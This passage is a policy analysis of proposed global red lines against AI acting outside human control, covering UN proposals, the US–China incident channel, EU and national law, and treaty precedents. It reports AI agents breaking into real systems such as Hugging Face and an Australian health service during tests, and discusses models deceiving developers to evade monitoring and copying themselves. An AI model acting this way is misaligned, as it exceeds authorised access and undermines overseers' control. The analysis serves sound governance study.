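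The terms "baselines" and "safeguards" describe thresholds rather than red lines. In the speech as Xinhua reported it, Guterres asked for a binding treaty only on autonomous weapons. His proposals on frontier AI may be easier to negotiate for that reason. Common evaluation methods would also be useful under any kind of rule, since the mapping of twenty jurisdictions discussed below found that governments often require tests without specifying what counts as passing.

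Earlier the same day, Euronews' Russian-language *Гутерриш призвал страны за год создать глобальные гарантии безопасности ИИ* (2026) reported that Guterres had urged countries to create a global system for managing AI risks within a year. That would move the target to late 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue it.

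The Security Council is the only UN body that could, in principle, impose a rule on every state. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States and China both hold vetoes, and their talks with each other have been much more modest.

### The US–China dialogue and warning channel

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Talks resumed in September 2026, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

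Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. According to statements from both governments, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange no later than November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitments are political and not legally binding.

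The Chinese statement refers to talks on AI, while the American one refers to talks on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the same technology. Elsewhere, including in the Sanders bill, superintelligence means a system that surpasses people at almost everything. An official who read the American statement that way might conclude that an ordinary AI agent hacking a hospital did not warrant using the channel.

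On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert or what either side should do after one. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical event for an attack.

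Suppose an American company is testing AI agents and they break into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese engineers would see a skilled attack from American servers, and their government might well assume that American intelligence was behind it. The American government could prevent retaliation by quickly sending evidence that a test had gone wrong, but only if it knew what had happened. OpenAI took a week longer than Hugging Face to realise that its own models were responsible, so in a similar case the Chinese government might discover the attack before the American government had anything to report. The channel would work much better if companies had to monitor their agents closely and report such incidents to their government at once.

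A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The agreement between Washington and Beijing would not help Australia learn of such a case.

The November round was supposed to fill some of these gaps. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list those subjects, and that a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange.

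Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day, Bessent described only one concrete result, the understanding about human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers his remarks on AI, chips and trade, does not mention the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

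The dialogue's ties to trade talks are also a weakness. China's commerce ministry described the September session as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent leads for the United States. It helps that finance and trade officials have the leaders' attention, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt talks about safety. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

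### What Washington and Beijing say about limits

Trump has fairly consistently said in public that he doesn't want new limits on AI. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice prosecutes people and companies after they break the law, which may deter a careless company but gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous system beforehand.

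Trump's administration has gone somewhat further in its diplomacy than he has in his posts. Bessent proposed the notification mechanism in the same week, and the voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in October includes independent audits. Washington seems willing to accept warnings, audits and exchanges of information as long as none of them slows American companies down. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

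Xi speaks more readily about limits on AI. Beside Trump in September, he said China and the United States should ensure that AI is "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). He did not propose a threshold, test or inspection on either occasion.

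China also has other aims. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organisation as a way to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer states are likely to agree, since a treaty that restricted frontier models could preserve the lead of those who already have them. Any red line that depended on tracking chips would have to overcome the same suspicion.

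### What existing law covers

The table sorts the main texts by legal force. Those closest to a red line on independent action bind almost nobody.

| Text | Legal force | What it contains on AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding on companies that supply models in the EU | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
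| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories must treat loss of control as a serious risk and not proceed while it is unacceptable |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Binding on large developers | Developers must report critical safety incidents |
| New South Wales assessment framework (2026) | Mandatory for the Australian state's own agencies | Limits on self-replication, and real-time kill switches |
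| India's AI guidelines (2025) | Voluntary | People must approve critical actions that a system would otherwise take alone |
| Emirati ethics principles (2022) | Voluntary | AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously |
| China's safety governance framework (2024, revised 2025) | Voluntary guidance | Loss of control is among the risks to prevent |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | General duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
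| US–China incident channel (2026) | Political commitment | Warnings about incidents that neither side has publicly defined |
| Türk's and Guterres's proposals (2026) | Speeches | Nothing that binds anyone |

The best survey of national rules is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026. It covers the EU and nineteen countries without a frontier developer, and leaves out the United States, China and military rules. It found 127 bans relevant to general-purpose AI: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

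In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. According to the survey, this is because governments could extend existing criminal law and online-safety rules to AI-generated child abuse images or deceptive content, but had nothing comparable for a system that escapes its owner. Hacking laws come closest, but they usually require that a person meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

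Nearly three-quarters of the existing prohibitions on loss of control are in documents from the United Arab Emirates. The prohibitions mostly use "should", which falls short of an obligation. The four approaches in the survey, from the Emirates, New South Wales, India and the EU, share no threshold or trigger, so negotiators could not build a treaty by combining what states already do.

The New South Wales framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. A red line on independent action would raise similar questions. But the framework applies only when the state's own agencies use AI, so it places no duty on developers such as OpenAI. Across all twenty jurisdictions, the survey found only four provisions that call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, three from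 New South Wales and one from India.

Most of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. Of these prohibitions, 56% include no means of detecting a breach, and more than half of the rest rely on the regulated company to monitor itself. The absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, lack a means of detection most often, in 27 of 39 cases. No prohibition in the survey specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

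Governments have created institutes to study AI models faster than they have given those institutes powers. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. According to the survey, Britain's AISI recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten test runs. Yet AISI tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order developers to change them.

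The two countries that build most frontier models prohibit little more. California's law, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, treats a loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident. The same category includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this seriously increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers normally must report such an incident to the state within fifteen days. The law is unusual in setting binding rules about independent action, but it does not forbid the conduct that developers must report.

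The 2024 version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from a national standards committee, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The 2025 revision added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. However, the framework is guidance, and China's binding rules on generative AI deal mainly with content, data and service registration. Xi's remarks about human control therefore match his government's technical guidance better than its law.

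### The EU's rules and their first test

The EU comes closest to binding law on loss of control. Its AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring and facial recognition, but not independent action. It gives extra duties to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a risk, but a preamble creates no duties.

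The code of practice names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and they must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level until they have reduced the risk. Each company largely sets this threshold itself, as it does in its own policies. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

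The Act is also the only law in the survey that requires model developers to report serious incidents. They must report "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline, so a company could dispute whether its report was late. The code gives its signatories five days to report a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Experts disagree about how far these rules reach. One argument in the survey is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe, which would leave the rest of the world no safer. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems stronger for loss of control, because a company is unlikely to train one version that obeys shutdown commands in Europe and another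 that ignores them elsewhere.

The Commission was reportedly preparing in early December to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their models' break-ins. These would be the first real test of the rules on independent action, and the companies have a plausible defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and all the break-ins happened during tests. The exemption would help OpenAI most, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the market. It would help less with models already on sale when the tests ran, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Nobody planned to test these models on real companies, so the Commission may have to decide whether a test that reaches the internet by accident still counts as research.

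## Would a prohibition hold, and is it the right instrument?

Supporters of a ban on AI acting outside human control want states to go beyond existing law, mainly because no government gains from a system its own people cannot stop. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

Wagman (2026) makes a fuller version of this argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. She doubts that the United States and China will soon agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. She would start with the risk of losing control of systems that can replicate, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors, because neither country would benefit from that.

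Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, collected predictions from fellows of a Washington think tank just before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. Emily Otto saw the problem of control as common ground and thought either country would frantically try to stop a self-improving system that had gone wrong. Kevin Allison expected at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for talks, because he thought Beijing's overriding concern was to protect the Communist Party. The summit produced a dialogue and a warning channel, much as Allison had predicted.

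A ban also suits irreversible harm, because regulators usually learn from accidents and cannot do so if the first serious accident does permanent damage. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, point out that flat bans are routine in product safety. American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and later banned powdered medical gloves. Randolph and Rotenberg argue that an assessment of an AI system has real consequences only if the answer can be "no go". Their examples support bans in principle more than they suggest a treaty would succeed, because American regulators can inspect American shops and the banned products offer no military advantage.

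A flat rule is also easier to enforce once investigators have established the facts. After the attack on Hugging Face, a rule requiring "adequate" safeguards would have led to a long argument about OpenAI's monitoring. Under a flat ban on break-ins, other states would have known at once whether to demand a penalty.

### When cheating pays

The United States and China share an interest in avoiding disaster, but each may still want an advantage. If developers in one country slow down while those in the other secretly carry on, the first country falls behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

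Suppose that a government gains *G* by cheating if nobody detects it and loses *S* if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*

Cheating is worthwhile as long as this is above zero, which means as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *S*). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the threshold is 10/50, so a 20% chance of detection is just enough to remove the incentive. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of gain to penalty matters.

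| What the government expects | Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest commercial lead | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The same lead, but half the penalty | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| A decisive military advantage | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| A decisive advantage and a hundred times the penalty | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

Inspectors might achieve a 20% chance of detection, but no known verification method comes close to 96% for a small hidden project. Few penalties short of war would match a gain of 1,000, and a state that expected to win a decisive advantage might not fear war either. Leaders act on the gain they believe superintelligence would give them, whether or not it is real.

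Fear that the other side will cheat also raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose the government would lose 100 if only its rival cheated, could prevent that loss by cheating successfully itself, and sees a 50% chance that the rival will cheat. Cheating is then worth 60 instead of 10 (the original 10 plus half of 100), and the chance of detection needed rises from 20% to 60%. This is why Wagman calls restraint rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

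The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses the gain. If inspectors discover a training run after it has finished, the state already has the model and may keep it. The state then expects to benefit from cheating as long as *p* is below *G*/*S*, which is 25% in the first example. In the third example it benefits even if detection is certain, because the penalty is only 40 and the model is worth 1,000. Inspectors therefore need to find a forbidden project before training finishes.

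Punishment matters even less when the feared harm is loss of control, because the harm also falls on the government that cheats. Suppose a secret project worth 1,000 has a 10% chance of escaping its makers' control, and they would lose 20,000 if it did. The expected loss is 2,000, so a government that believed these figures would not cheat even if nobody was watching. If it put the chance of escape at 1%, the expected loss would be only 200. Cheating would then be worth 800, and rivals would need a 95% chance of detecting it to deter it. Changing what leaders believe about the danger therefore has a much larger effect than the penalty of 40.

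Nobody chooses to lose control, so a penalty for it can deter only carelessness. After a severe enough loss of control, there may be nobody able to impose a penalty. A harsh penalty could even make matters worse if it led a company to hide an escaped copy of its AI system while there was still time to find it. States would do better to punish decisions people make beforehand, such as ignoring an alert or running a system without a working off switch, and to be lenient with those who report a loss of control promptly.

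Convincing evidence of danger may therefore improve compliance more than sanctions would. When the heads of several American AI companies called in September for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggests in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that China's position may change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, but the best-documented break-ins of 2026 all involved American models, and Chinese officials could see them as evidence of American carelessness rather than of a shared danger.

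### What earlier treaties suggest

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* rightly cites a series of treaties as proof that rivals can agree on binding rules, but some of those treaties have held much better than others.

| Treaty | How members check | What helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Inspectors track nuclear material | Enriched uranium is hard to make, and members get access to civil nuclear technology | Iraq hid a weapons programme; North Korea announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
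| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | No inspectors | Germs are hard to control as weapons, and most people find them abhorrent | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases (agreed 1987) | Members report production, and scientists measure the air | Few producers, good substitutes, aid for poorer countries and limits on trade with non-members | Illegal production in eastern China in the 2010s |
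| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | A permanent body inspects declared sites | Lists of chemicals, and cooperation from industry | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Mine Ban Treaty (agreed 1997) | Members report on themselves | Stigma, and the limited value of mines to many armies | The largest military powers stayed out, and some members have left |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. As with AI, states can do forbidden work at a small site with equipment that has many peaceful uses. The Soviet government had as much reason as anyone to fear a plague, but it expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, because admitting the accident would have exposed their breach of the treaty. A government that lost control of a forbidden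 AI system would have the same reason to lie.

Inspectors made the Chemical Weapons Convention considerably stronger. Its members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the *Global Call*. However, Syria did not declare part of its arsenal. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A similar power in an AI treaty might also go unused if governments feared that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

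The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. The essay is right about finished models but overstates the case for large training runs, which still depend on scarce chips.

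The Montreal Protocol has worked best, and cheating on it was unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell. By contrast, an undeclared copy of an AI system releases nothing that a neighbouring country could measure.

But negotiators could borrow the protocol's procedure for revising its limits. Members can tighten the limits on gases already on the list by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every member. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure to keep up with the technology. The main military powers have insisted on consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons, so they would probably resist a rule that let others outvote them.

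The Mine Ban Treaty shows that a coalition can create a lasting rule without the great powers, but also that members may leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments had decided they might need mines to defend themselves. A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might leave an AI treaty for the same reason.

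These precedents favour a narrow ban on things governments don't want to do anyway, such as running a system that nobody can stop. A ban on self-improvement would be much more like the Soviet case, because the work is useful, easy to describe as something else and possibly decisive in a conflict.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers also disagree about red lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. In the interviews, held in August and September 2025, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on whether red lines were a good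 response.

The study charts 19 people's opinions on red lines by employer: six at leading companies, three former employees of those companies, five academics, three others in industry and two at nonprofits. These groups are too small to show that where people work affects what they think of red lines. The study's main conclusion about employers is that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

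There are other reasons to be cautious about the split. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, so someone could reject a limit on research automation and still favour a ban on unauthorised copying. The first author alone categorised the answers, and Claude helped with the charts. The interviews also predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some interviewees' minds.

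One difficulty the researchers named was that a more concrete red line matches the underlying danger less closely. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being dangerous, or become dangerous without passing it. A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

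A professor from China also told the interviewers that people there think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, is years away if it is possible at all. This is one person's impression from before the 2026 incidents. But if Chinese officials share that view, they would put the chance of losing control closer to 1% than 10% in the earlier calculation, and would have less reason to keep an agreement.

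Several sceptics preferred transparency. One said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that all the interviewees wanted the government and the public to know more about what companies are developing, and wanted the government to get better at forecasting AI progress. It also recommends public funding for verification research, because without it any international limit would be practically unenforceable.

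### Too early, too late or too close

A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that any capability threshold set now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening. The history of replication partly supports this view, since Anthropic dropped its early replication trigger and nobody has reported an uncontrolled copy outside a test.

This objection is strong against bans on capabilities but much weaker against bans on conduct. A rule against AI systems copying themselves without permission would do very little harm even if it came years too early, because an owner who wants more copies can authorise them.

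A ban on conduct is more likely to take effect too late. Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that AI is nearing the red line, and on which development work should slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs she suggests include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power.

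This is sensible, but the signs would be open to dispute. A company that suddenly doubles its chip use may be preparing a dangerous model or may just have more customers. The United States and China would have to agree on how to tell the difference, though each would have a stake in the answer. Most of the signs are also visible only from inside a company, so a rival government could not check them by itself.

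Even if the line were well placed, developers would tend to build right up to it. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit cruisers to 10,000 tons, and their navies then built cruisers of about 10,000 tons. Building up to a limit is harmless if the limit includes a good safety margin, but AI tests are too imprecise for anyone to be sure how large the margin is. Regulators could require developers to stop well short of the line, and to stop earlier when the tests are less certain.

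Developers could also exploit the wording. If a treaty banned AI systems from starting copies of themselves on computers that the owner had not listed, a company could list every machine at a large cloud provider, and the rule would then permit almost anything. Inspectors could reject such a list as meaningless only if the treaty let them judge its purpose as well as its form, which would reduce some of the clarity that makes a flat ban attractive.

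### How much surveillance would it take?

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how controls on AI could spread. If a government wants to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, restricting chips or the best closed models gains it only a few months, because downloadable models soon catch up. It then has to restrict downloadable models, and perhaps paid access to other models. Eventually it may require a licence for every release, or control where AI researchers can travel. Each new technology could then lead to demands for similar controls.

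Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as their historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Strict enforcement of the restrictions could have prevented much of this commerce.

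Their essay is about people misusing AI, though, and the amount of surveillance needed to stop AI from acting independently depends on what is banned. Inspecting the off switches in large data centres would affect a few dozen companies and governments. Finding every copy of an AI that runs on sixteen chips would mean searching homes and offices. A ban on research would require states to watch scientists. The draft treaty that proposes such a ban acknowledges that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but its drafters believe that the current race to develop AI creates more.

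Kapoor and Narayanan also consider a government measure more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it responds to harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By these criteria, a ban on break-ins by AI agents needs less justification, because the harm has already happened, the burden falls on the developer whose agents caused it, and legislatures would have to ratify the treaty. A ban on models with a dormant ability to replicate needs much more, because it would also punish developers whose models had done nothing.

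### Licences, reports, halts and resilience

Governments also have several alternatives to a ban. The table shows what each might have changed in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Approach | Possible effect on the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unauthorised break-ins | OpenAI would have faced a known penalty, and so a stronger reason to isolate its tests | Applies only after a breach |
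| Licensing | A regulator could have required better isolation before allowing the tests | Gives officials great power over research and publication |
| Thresholds that trigger safeguards | OpenAI might have had to monitor the agents' reasoning during the tests | Companies can dispute whether a model has reached the threshold |
| Incident reporting | OpenAI would have had to report that agents were reaching the internet in May | Nobody has to stop |
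| General halt | OpenAI might never have built the model | Highest cost, and the most to verify |
| Resilience | Hugging Face might have kept the agents out or caught them sooner | Cannot reverse a permanent loss of control |

Licensing is less crude than a ban because a regulator can judge each case. It works only if the regulator is competent and independent, and governments can use the power for other ends. Field notes that the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. Someone worried about loss of control might be glad that a government could act so fast, but Kapoor and Narayanan would see the suspension as the start of the process they describe.

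Thresholds and incident reports are easier to introduce because companies and some governments already use them. Reports would also help a ban to work by making breaches more likely to be detected, which strengthens deterrence. An honest report of a near miss can also reveal a weakness before anyone crosses the line. But filing every report on time doesn't ensure that a company understands the system it is running.

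A general halt would go much further than a red line on independent action. The draft treaty would stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Its drafters admit that this would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Anyone who shares that view will find a ban on unauthorised copying inadequate, since a superintelligent system might cause that harm without copying itself.

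In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing" development, or slowing it until safety work caught up. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had called for the tools to make this possible. According to Leicht and Singer, the companies would first have to agree on what to slow, which might be the growth of models' abilities or the computing power used for new models. They would then need a way to check on each other, probably through independent evaluators working inside each company. Governments would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation, including possible antitrust problems, and make the slowdown binding on any company that refused to join. Anton Leicht warns that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer carried on.

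The last alternative is to accept that powerful models will spread and to prepare for the consequences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation built around this idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They want many defences at once, with resilience at the centre because it is the most neglected. They criticise both the AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and the critics who rely mainly on slowing AI down.

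Resilience means that society can withstand harm and recover from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of computer worms, which companies countered by fixing flaws faster, building safer browsers and operating systems, and paying people who found weaknesses, rather than by restricting access to computers. The same approach should work fairly well against AI agents that copy themselves, since the models in Air and colleagues' tests spread to poorly protected machines. With fewer such machines, an escaped copy would have fewer places to go. A government can start this work alone, without trusting a rival, and it helps against downloaded models that no treaty could recall.

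Building resilience would take time, however. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. They also point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an escaped agent. Slow institutional change may therefore soften AI's effect on jobs while leaving hospitals exposed to agents that can already break in.

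Resilience also depends on being able to recover. If an escaped copy spreads slowly through badly protected servers, engineers can find it, repair the servers and learn from the episode. They could do much less about a system that nobody could shut down, so prevention would matter far more than preparation there.
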